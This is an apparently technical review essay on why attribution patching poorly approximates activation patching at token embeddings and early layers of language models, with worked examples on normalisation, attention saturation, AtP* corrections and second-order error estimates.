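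When models were asked whether the mixture was red, the answer shifted smoothly between "yes" and "no". Llama 3 answered "yes" throughout when asked whether it was a fruit. When asked for its most common colour, several models answered "green" in the middle, although they gave other colours for apples and for bananas. The models had never encountered these intermediate vectors in training, yet their answers remained sensible, which is evidence against the idea that a network behaves arbitrarily between tokens.

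Smooth changes need not be linear. Marro and colleagues measured the shape of the change on 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions each, using 40 steps between the two versions of each question. They excluded questions whose two versions had different numbers of tokens. They then divided the steepest slope of the answer's probability by its range. If position along the line runs from 0 to 1, a linear change scores 1 and a jump within a single step scores about 40. Model averages ranged from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3, with an overall average of 6.2.

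The gradient at a token depends on where the steepest point lies, which the score doesn't measure. The function g scores 4.8 between neighbouring integers and is steepest at the tokens, so the estimate is too large. An S-shaped curve with a score of 6 is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at the tokens, so the estimate is close to zero.

These measurements also use probabilities, and the output softmax can make a probability change nonlinearly even if the logits change linearly. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and the logit difference between them rises linearly from −12 to 12. The probability of "yes" then follows an S-shaped curve with a score of 6. Attribution patching would give an estimate near zero for the probability but an exact one for the logit difference.

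The same applies to the "green" answers. Suppose the logit for "red" falls linearly from 10 to 0, the logit for "yellow" rises linearly from 0 to 10, and the logit for "green" stays at 6. If all other tokens have negligible probability, "green" has a probability of about 2% at either end and 58% in the middle. A new answer can therefore appear halfway between two tokens even when the logits change linearly.

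Marro and colleagues also checked whether the probability of "yes" or "no" left the range between its endpoint values. It did so by at least 0.05 in 21% of cases, from 10% in Gemma 2 to 32% in Llama 3. In the other 79%, the outputs did not swing widely like g, which overshoots by 26% of the difference between its endpoints. Linear logits can push a probability above both endpoints, as they do for "green", but they can't push it below both. A dip below both would therefore be clear evidence of nonlinear logits, but the measure combines dips with rises.

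They suggest a possible reason for the smoothness when discussing a different experiment, in which they varied how long a token "lasts" by changing its weight in attention. Models responded continuously to shortened tokens too. They write that this might be because neural networks are smooth function approximators, but that it needs more research.

Soft prompts are another case of useful inputs that match no token. To make one, researchers freeze a model's weights, put a few vectors before the embedded text, and train those vectors by gradient descent until the model performs a task well. The trained vectors need not be near any vocabulary vector. Their success shows that the network responds usefully to inputs outside its vocabulary and that the gradient there points in a helpful direction. But training recomputes the gradient after every small step, whereas attribution patching uses a single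 gradient for the whole replacement, so soft prompts can work well even where attribution patching fails.

### MLP 0 as an extended embedding

Nanda cited discreteness to explain the poor estimates at MLP 0. In his view, MLP 0 in GPT-2 Small acts largely as an extension of the embedding. Later layers use its output where one would expect them to use the token embedding, so whatever makes the embedding hard to approximate should also affect MLP 0.

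He traces this role to weight tying: GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. If a tied model had no layers in between, the logit for token B after token A would be the dot product of their embeddings. Order doesn't affect a dot product, so "York" after "New" would get the same logit as "New" after "York". A vector also tends to have a large dot product with itself, so the model would often predict the current token again. According to the GPT-Neo thread, this nearly always happens when GPT-2's output matrix is applied directly to its embeddings. A tied model needs an early layer to turn each token's vector into something more useful, and MLP 0 can do this one token at a time.

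*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) supports the premise that tied vectors suit their output role better than their input role. It compares tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B using a tuned lens, a learned map that predicts the model's final output from an earlier layer. At the input layer, the prediction diverged from the actual output by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. This difference is consistent with extra work for the tied model's early layers, but the comparison does not isolate the contribution of MLP 0.

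The best evidence for MLP 0's role in GPT-2 Small comes from a deletion experiment in *Copy Suppression*. After MLP 0 had read the token embedding and added its own output to the residual stream, the researchers subtracted the embedding from the stream. The average loss on the first 1,024 tokens of each of 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so on average the later layers did not need the original embedding. A participant in the GPT-Neo thread reported that removing MLP 0 "completely kills performance", while removing other MLPs does not. The same participant thought that the attention heads in layer 0 do little, which would make MLP 0's output depend mostly on the token at its own position. The participant had medium confidence in these claims and had not checked other sizes of GPT-2.

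An extended embedding still only approximates what later layers read. *Copy Suppression* tested this on the layer 10 head it studies. The researchers took important tokens, which received an average attention weight of 0.21, and kept only the part of each token's vector that lay along its extended embedding. The median attention weight fell by 0.09. It fell by only 0.06 when they instead used a vector that included the output of all layers before the head but blocked information from almost all other tokens, so layers after MLP 0 seem to add more information about the token.

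Weight tying can't be the whole explanation if models with separate input and output matrices use MLP 0 in the same way. Pythia and Llama-2 have separate matrices, and *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) represents tokens by the output of MLP 0 in both, as well as in GPT-2. With this representation, the paper finds heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2" in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also applies the first MLP to the embeddings before analysing what heads do, in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where leaving it out gave better results. These findings show that MLP 0's output often represents the token in a form that later heads can use, but showing that those heads ignore the original embedding would take a deletion experiment like the one on GPT-2 Small.

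The output of MLP 0 may also have more linear structure than Nanda expected. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues split the representation of a token such as "February" into one part for its place in a sequence and another for the type of sequence. Combining the place from "February" with the type from "Monday" gives a vector for "Tuesday". The combined vector decoded to the correct token for every pair they held out from training. However, the head that maps an item to the next one in its sequence did not always work on the combined vectors. The experiment also covered only ordered items such as numbers, days and months.

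If later layers of GPT-2 Small depend mostly on MLP 0's output, then swapping that output should have nearly the same true effect as swapping the token itself, but the gradient estimates of the two effects can still differ. The metric can be written as F(MLP₀(e)), where F is everything after MLP 0. The estimate at MLP 0's output linearizes only F, while the estimate at the embedding e linearizes both F and MLP 0. If MLP 0 is strongly nonlinear between tokens, as a function that assigns a new vector to each of 50,000 tokens might be, the embedding estimate has an extra source of error, which could add to the error from F or partly cancel it. The poor estimates at MLP 0's output can't come from MLP 0's nonlinearity, because that patch bypasses it, so they must come from the size of the change or from the layers above.

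## The size of the change and the effect of normalisation

Patching a token embedding replaces almost everything in the residual stream at that position, whereas patching a head in a later layer changes a small part of a vector with a larger norm. A linear estimate of the embedding patch's effect could be poor even if the vocabulary were continuous. The size of a change affects the accuracy of a linear estimate for any curved function, and for normalisation we can calculate this effect exactly.

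### How large a patch is

Normalisation divides the residual stream by its own size, so, as Nanda points out, a patch should be judged small or large relative to the rest of the stream. A step of length 10 can greatly change the direction of a vector of length 20, but it barely changes the direction of one of length 400.

A patch at the start of GPT-2 Small replaces everything in the residual stream except the position vector. By the rough estimates above, the resulting change is about as long as the embedding, or somewhat longer.

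The stream then grows. In informal measurements of GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of its entries was about 2 after the first layer and almost 16 after the last, which correspond to lengths of roughly 55 and 440. In GPT-2 XL, the stream lengthens by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. An MLP's output there is between a third and a half as long as the stream, and the output of an attention block, which combines 25 heads, is shorter.

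Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied newer models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, dividing the length of each block's output by the length of the stream it joins. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions showed a similar pattern, but in Qwen 3 32B the early layers contributed less than the late ones. Csordás and colleagues expect the ratio to fall with depth because all blocks start training with outputs of about the same length, while the stream grows as it accumulates them. Later layers could learn larger weights to compensate, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this.

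These ratios describe whole outputs, but a patch changes a component's output only by the difference between its outputs on the two prompts. For a late head that mostly processes shared context, that difference may be much smaller than the output itself. The output of MLP 0 in GPT-2 Small depends mainly on the token at its own position, so swapping that token may replace most of the output. This could explain why Nanda's estimates were poor for MLP 0 but good for the next few MLPs. Output size alone would not explain it if GPT-2 Small resembled Llama, where early blocks make contributions of similar relative size.

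### The derivative of normalisation

The core of normalisation is the function n(v) = v/|v|, which keeps the direction of a vector and sets its length to 1. Let u = v/|v| be the current direction, and let δ be a small step. To first order, the length of v changes by u · δ, so the product rule gives

change in n(v) ≈ δ/|v| − v(u · δ)/|v|² = (δ − (u · δ)u)/|v|

The term (u · δ)u is the part of the step δ that lies along v. Subtracting it leaves only the part perpendicular to v, so the derivative is zero along v and 1/|v| in directions perpendicular to it. The other operations in LayerNorm and RMSNorm are linear, so they add no error.

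The vector v = (3, 0) normalises to (1, 0). A step of (0, 0.3) is perpendicular to v, so the estimated change is (0, 0.1). The exact result is (3, 0.3)/3.015, or about (0.995, 0.0995). The second coordinate therefore changes by about 0.0995, close to the estimated 0.1, and the first falls by only about 0.005.

Replacing v with (0, 3) is a step of (−3, 3), and the estimated change in the normalised vector is (0, 1). The true change is (−1, 1), because the normalised vector goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the first coordinate represents the old token and the second the new one, the estimate accounts for adding the new token but not for removing the old one.

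The zero slope along v is correct for small steps. Shrinking (3, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the normalised vector at (1, 0), so removing some of the old content has no effect unless the new content is also present. The gradient does not capture this interaction between removing the old content and adding the new.

For two vectors of equal length with directions u and w and cosine similarity c, the true change is w − u and the estimated change is w − cu. The error is (1 − c)u, and its length relative to the true change is √((1 − c)/2), which is close to zero for similar vectors. At the similarities quoted earlier for GPT-2 Small, this relative error is 62% for typical tokens (c = 0.225) and 49% for close variants (c = 0.520). The shared position vector probably lowers both figures, because adding it to both token vectors makes them more similar.

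These percentages describe the vector that enters the first block, but the error in the metric depends on how the model uses that vector. In the example, the estimate is exact if the metric is the second coordinate of the normalised vector. If the metric is the second coordinate minus the first, as in a comparison of two names, the true change is 2 and the estimate is 1.

### When gradient × input is exactly zero

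The same derivative has a more drastic consequence for gradient × input, which estimates the effect of shrinking a vector x to zero. That step lies entirely along x. If x can affect the metric M only through n(x), then M is the same at x, 2x and 10x. Its slope along x is zero, so

∇M(x) · x = 0

Single entries of the vector can still have positive or negative scores, but these always cancel in the sum.

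Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived this result for LayerNorm, including the small constant ε that real implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If x is the input of the normalisation and y its output, then

∇M(x) · x = (1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x))) ∇M(y) · y

The factor in front equals ε/(ε + Var(x)). With ε = 10⁻¹² and a variance of 0.01, only one ten-billionth of the score remains. Ali and colleagues define the variance over the tokens of a sequence, whereas language models usually compute it over the entries of a single token's vector. The algebra is the same, but normalising each vector separately makes every token's score zero, not just the total.

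BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, meets the condition exactly. It adds together a token embedding, a position vector and a segment vector, which marks the sentence that the token belongs to. It then normalises the sum, and every later layer receives only the normalised result. Gradient × input for the summed embedding is therefore zero for every token, text and metric.

Using the token embedding alone gives a nonzero score that is hard to interpret. The token, position and segment embeddings (t, p and s) have the same gradient g, and g · (t + p + s) = 0, so g · t = −g · (p + s). The word's score is therefore the combined score for its position and segment with the sign reversed. Attribution patching avoids the zero score because its step, t′ − t, usually has a component perpendicular to the summed vector. But its estimate equals g · (t′ + p + s), so removing the old token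 contributes nothing to it.

When Ali and colleagues tested gradient × input on classifiers with BERT's embedding module, it ranked words much better than chance. Scores of exactly zero could not rank words better than chance, so the team probably took the gradient after the first normalisation.

Gradient × input is not exactly zero in GPT-2 because the residual connection carries the unnormalised vector past each block. In x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x)), doubling x leaves the attention output unchanged but doubles the first term, so the vector entering the next normalisation points in a different direction. Suppose x is (3, 0) and the block adds (0, 4). The sum (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8), and gradient × input for the first coordinate is 0.384. If the block added nothing, it would be zero.

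This only partly solves the problem. For the summed token and position vectors, gradient × input measures the effect of changing the balance between that sum and what the blocks add to it. It leaves out everything that the first attention block reads from the sum. In the deletion experiment described above, the later layers of GPT-2 Small hardly needed the original embedding once MLP 0 had added its output. If attention in layer 0 also adds little, gradient × input could be close to zero for a very important token. This prediction is based on the architecture and one experiment on average loss, and it would be easy to check by comparing the scores with the effects of replacing tokens.

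### Patches near the output

The size of the step could explain why Nanda's estimates for the residual stream failed even near the last layer, where his estimates for single heads were good.

After the last block, the logit difference is a linear function of the normalised stream. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. Suppose also that the two streams have equal length and cosine similarity c. The true effect of the patch is then 6, and the gradient-based estimate is 3 + 3c. If the streams are unrelated (c = 0), the estimate is half the true effect. If c = 0.9, the estimate is 5.7, or 5% too low. A difference in length adds another error. If the clean stream is 20% longer than the corrupted one, the estimate is 20% larger, but the true effect is the same.

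Nanda blames LayerNorm for the failure near the output, but the calculation shows that the final normalisation causes a large error only if the two residual streams differ substantially in direction or length. Prompts that differ in one name may well have similar streams by that point. The effect of a patch made a few layers earlier also passes through attention blocks and MLPs.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the role of normalisation by removing it from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, which makes the operation linear. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model, so they removed one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned in between. After 300 steps, GPT-2 Small without normalisation had a loss of 3.08 on web text, compared with 3.01 for a normalised copy fine-tuned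 equally long and 3.10 for the original.

They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 indirect object prompts, patching the residual stream before each block. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors across positions and compared the total with that of the fine-tuned copy. The average improvement was −0.026 on a normalised logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the estimates were slightly less accurate without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear operations.

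This is the best available evidence against normalisation as the main cause in GPT-2 Small. It also applies to the embedding, because the patch before the first block is a patch at the embedding, although the reported average combines all layers. The experiment provides less evidence about the final normalisation, because even the last patch still had an attention block and an MLP after it. In the model without LayerNorm, the estimate for a patch made after both would be exact, since only linear operations remain. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the other parts of the model respond to a patch.

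Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation but kept the MLPs' activation functions. This also did not change the size of the step, and a large step can still cross curved regions of the attention softmax and the MLPs. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector to the stream at one layer changes the outputs of later blocks nonlinearly, mostly because of normalisation and the activation functions in the MLPs.

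### Freezing the normalisation factor

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and change only the gradient, as Nanda suggests. The forward pass computes the normalisation factor |v| as usual, but the backward pass treats it as a constant, so the estimated change becomes δ/|v| and keeps the part of the step along v. The table compares both estimates for three steps from v = (3, 0).

| Step | True change in n(v) | Ordinary gradient | Frozen factor |
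|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3) | (−0.005, 0.0995) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| (0.3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| (−3, 3) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Freezing is exact for normalisation whenever the old and new vectors have the same length, however far apart they are. The ordinary gradient is accurate when the change is small. Freezing therefore suits replacing a whole embedding or stream with one of similar length, but it can worsen the estimate for a small component that lies partly along the stream.

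Ali and colleagues found that freezing normalisation improved gradient × input. They replaced every word in a text with an "unknown" token, restored the original words from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On a set of film-review sentences, the area under the resulting curve was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for ordinary gradient × input and 0.907 with frozen normalisation. With equivalent tests on images and molecules, freezing normalisation improved the result on all nine datasets, while freezing the attention weights instead of normalisation improved it on six. The scores therefore ranked the inputs better, but these tests don't measure how close any score was to the effect of replacing that input.

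In a different measurement, Baroni and colleagues tested how much error freezing causes in direct logit attribution. This method uses the stored factor of the final LayerNorm to estimate a head's effect on a logit, excluding any effect through later blocks. They compared the estimate with the exact result of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Across the heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect.

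Rescaling may explain how such small components produce such a large error. The comparison used the logit of the correct token. If that logit is 20 and removing a head shortens the stream by 2%, renormalising raises the logit by about 0.4, which could be about as large as the head's own contribution. A difference between two logits would be less affected, because it is usually much smaller than either logit.

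Nanda considers freezing the normalisation factor principled if the model does not use normalisation for meaningful computation, and "pretty broken" if it does. The small rise in loss after Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm suggests that GPT-2 can work without it, but the original model does use it for at least one purpose. Some neurons in the last MLP, known as confidence neurons, affect all logits almost equally and work by changing the normalisation factor, so freezing it would hide most of what they do. Replacing the output of any of three such neurons with its average raised the loss of GPT-2 Medium, but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

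When one token embedding is swapped for another, freezing the first normalisation is accurate if the lengths of the two vectors entering it match. The same condition applies to the residual stream at every later normalisation, and it can be checked with the two forward passes that attribution patching already runs. However, the result from GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm suggests that freezing would leave much of the error even where the lengths match.

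## Curvature in the layers above the embedding

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate in GPT-2 Small, so most of the error there probably comes from the attention softmax, the product of attention weights and values, and the MLP activation functions. A token embedding enters the residual stream through only a lookup and an addition, so any curvature that affects a patch at the embedding lies in the layers above it.

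### Paths through later layers

In GPT-2, a change to the embedding reaches the first layer's MLP directly and through the resulting change in the attention block's output. The next layer receives the original change along with the changes to the attention and MLP outputs.

Kramár and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over paths, each passing through some of the later layers and skipping the rest. In a 12-layer model, the embedding has 2¹² = 4,096 paths to the output, while a component in the last layer has one. Many of these paths may contribute little to the gradient, because a typical component's effect is roughly independent of most layers.

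Curvature also compounds along a path. If the metric is F(G(x)), its second derivative is

F″(G(x)) · G′(x)² + F′(G(x)) · G″(x)

so the curvature of each function contributes, scaled by the slope of the other. Zhang and Wang point out that bounds on the total curvature can grow multiplicatively with depth, and for this reason they state their theorems for single patches instead of whole networks. The terms can also have opposite signs, so extra layers make a large error possible without making it certain.

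In GPT-2 Small, Nanda's estimates were good for heads but poor for MLP 0. Depth alone can't explain this difference, because a head in layer 0 has at least as many nonlinear operations above it as MLP 0 does. A more likely reason is that head patches are smaller.

### Saturation

A function is saturated where it is nearly flat. Nanda expects large errors when a patch moves an important activation out of a saturated region, because the gradient there is close to zero. He lists three places where this can happen: attention weights close to zero or one, MLP neurons with strongly negative inputs, and the log probability of a token the model already predicts confidently.

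When only one token's score changes, the attention softmax reduces to a sigmoid. Let z be that token's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. The token's attention weight is then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has slope p(1 − p). The linear estimate of the change in p is this slope times the change in z.

| Change in z | Attention weight | True change | Linear estimate |
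|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | 0.998 to 0.119 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.119 to 0.998 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.500 to 1.000 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.356 |

At a score of z = 6, the token already receives almost all of the attention, so a small change in its score makes almost no difference. The gradient therefore gives an estimate about 45 times too small for the change in attention weight when the score drops to −2. The reverse step starts on a steeper part of the curve, and its estimate is only 4% too small. For an upward step of the same size from z = 0, the estimate is four times too large and implies an attention weight of 2.5, although no weight can exceed 1.

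Saturation can also give an estimate the wrong sign. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, has a slope of about −0.012 at an input of −3. Raising the input to 2 increases the output by 1.96, but the linear estimate is a decrease of 0.06.

Zhang and Wang's measurements show how much error a single activation function can add. They patched MLP neurons either just before or just after the activation function. Both patches have the same true effect and the same layers above them. In Pythia-2.8B, the median relative error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. In Pythia-410M, it was 35.2% before and 4.3% after, compared with 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream.

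A patch at the embedding passes through many such functions at once. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, it changes the queries, keys and values of 12 heads at that position and the inputs to 3,072 neurons. Some of the resulting errors may cancel, since some estimates will be too large and others too small. They are less likely to cancel if the answer depends on a few attention weights.

### Recomputing the attention weights

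Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\*, a modified form of attribution patching that corrects for saturated attention and cancellation. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They applied it at single positions to individual MLP neurons, measured after the activation function, and to the queries, keys, values and outputs of individual attention heads. They did not test token embeddings, whole layers or the residual stream.

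In one of their prompt pairs, Pythia-12B had to name the country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. In many of these cases, the patch greatly changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation were the cause.

Their correction computes the first nonlinear operation exactly and linearises only what follows. For a query, it takes these steps:

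1. Run both prompts and store the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the replacement query with the original keys, and apply the softmax to get the new attention weights w′.
3. Subtract the original weights w, and multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights:

estimated effect = ∇M(w) · (w′ − w)

In the example step from z = 6 to z = −2, the correction uses the true change of −0.878 instead of −0.020. The layers above the softmax can still introduce an error.

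Keys take more computation because replacing one key affects the weights of every query that can attend to it. Computing each replacement separately would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Because changing one key's score rescales all the other weights by a common factor, this can be reduced to time proportional to the square of the length. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

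On the Barcelona prompts, the correction removed most of the serious underestimates among attention components. Even without it, attribution patching found important components with less compute than the other search methods that Kramár and colleagues tried. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, so it does not seem to need closely matched prompts. The study assessed rankings of components and did not measure how close the estimates were to the true effects, so its results don't show how much of the numerical error the correction removes.

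The same idea could extend to the embedding by computing layer 0 exactly and using the gradient for everything above it. This would amount to attribution patching on the residual stream after layer 0, at every position that the new token affects. Estimates for the early residual stream were poor in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, so the improvement might be small. Computing more layers exactly would reduce the error further, but computing all of them exactly is activation patching.

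### Cancellation between paths

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through its effect on later layers. If these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the component look unimportant. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

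Kramár and colleagues address this problem with GradDrop, the second part of AtP\*. GradDrop runs the backward pass once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The final score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but it is now high enough for a researcher to notice the component.

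In Pythia-12B, GradDrop substantially raised the ranks of the three most underestimated neurons on the Barcelona prompts. For two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so later layers must have cancelled much of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts.

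The embedding of a swapped token is less likely to disappear from the rankings in this way, because its true effect is the whole difference in the metric between the two prompts, which is usually large by design. But the estimate still adds up contributions of different signs from many paths, so it can be far off even if each path has only a moderate error.

### Changes that matter only in combination

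Attention multiplies weights by values, which creates another source of error. If a patch changes a weight w by Δw and a value v by Δv, the product changes by

wΔv + vΔw + ΔwΔv

The gradient estimate includes the first two terms and omits the third. Suppose the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the value falls from 1 to −1. The first two terms are −0.2 and 0.8, so the estimate is 0.6. The omitted term is −1.6, which makes the true change −1.0. The estimate has the wrong sign even though it uses the exact changes in both the weight and the value.

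This error does not arise in a head when a patch replaces only its key or only its value at one position, because the other factor stays fixed. A new token embedding changes both, so accurate estimates for separate keys and values, like those Nanda found, do not imply an accurate estimate for the embedding that produces them.

Nanda describes a broader version of the problem, multi-feature dependence, in which the output depends on a combination of features. For example, if inputs a and b are each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), the product ab equals 1 only if both are present, while a + b − ab equals 1 if at least one is present.

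| Metric | Change in (a, b) | True effect | Sum of linear estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: ab | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed: ab | (1, 1) to (0, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| Either enough: a + b − ab | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Either enough: a + b − ab | (1, 1) to (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |

Gradients at the starting point don't show the joint effect of two inputs. When both inputs are needed and both are absent, the gradient for each is zero because adding only one changes nothing.

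Nanda gives the example of a fact about Bill Gates. Activation patching only "Bill" or only "Gates" would do little to help a model recall the fact, so the linear estimate for each token could be accurate. The error appears when a researcher adds the two scores and treats the sum as the effect of the whole name. Patching a later activation, after the model has recognised the name, avoids this problem.

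A single embedding can contain interacting features too. Replacing "John" with "Mary" may change the model's representation of the word's gender, spelling and frequency at once. If a later layer responds to a combination of these features, the error is in the estimate for that one token, so comparing the tokens separately would not avoid it.

### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang divide the error of attribution patching into two parts:

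error = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ), where |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

As before, δ is the step and H is the matrix of second derivatives at its start. The first part includes the interactions between different entries of the activation. The remainder Φ(δ) arises because the second derivatives change along the step, and L₃ bounds how quickly they change. Doubling the step's length multiplies the first part by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so the first part becomes a less reliable guide as steps get longer.

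They use the first part to define a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimated effect|)

If the remainder is small, R approximates the error as a fraction of the estimate. An R of 0.1 then means an error of about 10%, while an R near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing R takes one more backward pass but no activation patching.

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could detect estimates that were off by more than 50%. For heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the area under the ROC curve was 0.70. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 0.5. They then split the components into quarters by the length of the step, and separately by the size of the true effect. Apart from the lowest quarter of each split, the area was above 0.97 in every model tested. The score therefore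 seems to be least reliable for components with very short steps or very small effects.

An embedding patch would normally fall outside those lowest quarters, but Zhang and Wang did not test token embeddings. The attention example also shows how the score can fail for long steps. For a sigmoid, the score simplifies to |δ| · |1 − 2p|/2.

- **From z = 6 to −2:** The score is 4.0, which correctly signals a large error. Adding the second-order term only changes the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098, still far from the true change of −0.878.
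- **From z = −2 to 6:** The score is 3.0, although the estimate is only 4% too small.
- **From z = 0 to 8:** The score is zero, although the estimate is four times too large. The sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint, so the second-order term vanishes there.

Zhang and Wang also checked the bound on the remainder, estimating L₃ for attention heads from the curvature at three points along each step. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The failures in GPT-2 Small were concentrated in layer 0. The remainder cannot exceed a true upper bound, so three points must have been too few to capture how quickly the curvature changed in that layer.

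### Local and network curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response to a patch, and little from the curvature of the patched component itself. For MLP neurons, they compared local curvature with network curvature. The local curvature was f″(z), the second derivative of the neuron's activation function f at its input z. The network curvature was the second derivative of the metric with respect to z. Across three model families, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the local curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%.

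If this argument is right, we can't predict how well a linear estimate will work for a component by examining that component alone. This would count against explanations based only on the embedding, such as those that cite the size or shape of the vocabulary.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, however. If M is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the network curvature is

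M′ · f″(z) + M″ · f′(z)²

The local curvature f″(z) is multiplied here by M′, the slope of everything above the neuron, which varies between neurons and can be positive or negative. So even if the layers above were perfectly linear (M″ = 0), making the activation function the only source of error, f″(z) could have almost no correlation with the network curvature. The ratio of 2 to 66 also depends on the units of the metric.

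However, measuring after the activation function instead of before it reduced the median error in Pythia-2.8B from 35.4% to 6.2%, so for these neurons that function, the nearest nonlinear operation, caused most of the error.

After normalisation, the nonlinear operations nearest the embedding are the attention in layer 0 and MLP 0. They could be a large source of error, but they can't be the only one, because Nanda's estimates were also poor at the output of MLP 0. The main argument against explanations that look only at the embedding is that looking up and adding a vector is linear, so the embedding has no curvature of its own. This argument doesn't depend on the correlation.

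### Plateaus and abrupt changes

Second derivatives describe curvature only at the start of a step, but the true effect depends on the whole step. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed the output along whole steps in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran two prompts and recorded each one's residual stream vector after the first layer at the last position. They then replaced one vector with each of 50 evenly spaced points on the line to the other and measured how far the final residual stream moved.

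Janiak and colleagues compared the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same text ending in "in" instead of "very". Along the line between the two, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed near either end and changed abruptly in between. They call the flat areas stable regions. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. They found the same contrast in two more pairs of each kind.

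For the dissimilar pairs, the logit difference between the top two predictions also followed the flat, steep, flat pattern. Logits are computed before the output softmax, so the softmax can't be the cause here, although it could be for the S-shaped probability curves that Marro and colleagues measured between token embeddings.

A gradient taken on a plateau underestimates the effect. If the metric makes only 3% of its total change over the first 30% of the step, at a constant slope, the estimate is one tenth of the true effect. Reversing the patch would not help if the other end is equally flat. Plateaus would fit the underestimates that Marks and colleagues found in early layers of Pythia-70M, although Janiak and colleagues did not compute attribution patching estimates.

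Their experiment is nearly equivalent to patching the embedding. The pairs quoted above differ only in the last token, and the causal mask prevents that token from affecting earlier positions. Completing the step after the first layer therefore reproduces the other prompt's output exactly, as replacing the embedding would. Results partway through the step could still differ, because the first layer might make the change more or less abrupt.

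In Qwen2-1.5B, which has 28 layers, patching after layer 7 gave smoother curves than patching after layer 1, but the curves still had a clear jump near the middle. This fits with linear estimates improving with depth, though the comparison consists only of plots for one model.

Janiak and colleagues also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages. The median curve was steeper in larger models and became steeper as training progressed. In randomly initialised models, it was close to a straight line. Untrained models contain the same types of nonlinear operation as trained ones, so the plateaus must depend on the learned weights. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Similar and dissimilar prompts also differed less in the larger Qwen2 models.

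An older explanation for unreliable gradients is that they vary over much smaller distances. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi and colleagues, 2017) studied deep networks at the start of training and found that, without skip connections, gradients at nearby inputs became less correlated as networks got deeper, until they resembled white noise. Such a gradient would poorly predict the effect of even a small change to the input. Skip connections made the problem much milder, and transformers also have them, in the form of the residual stream.

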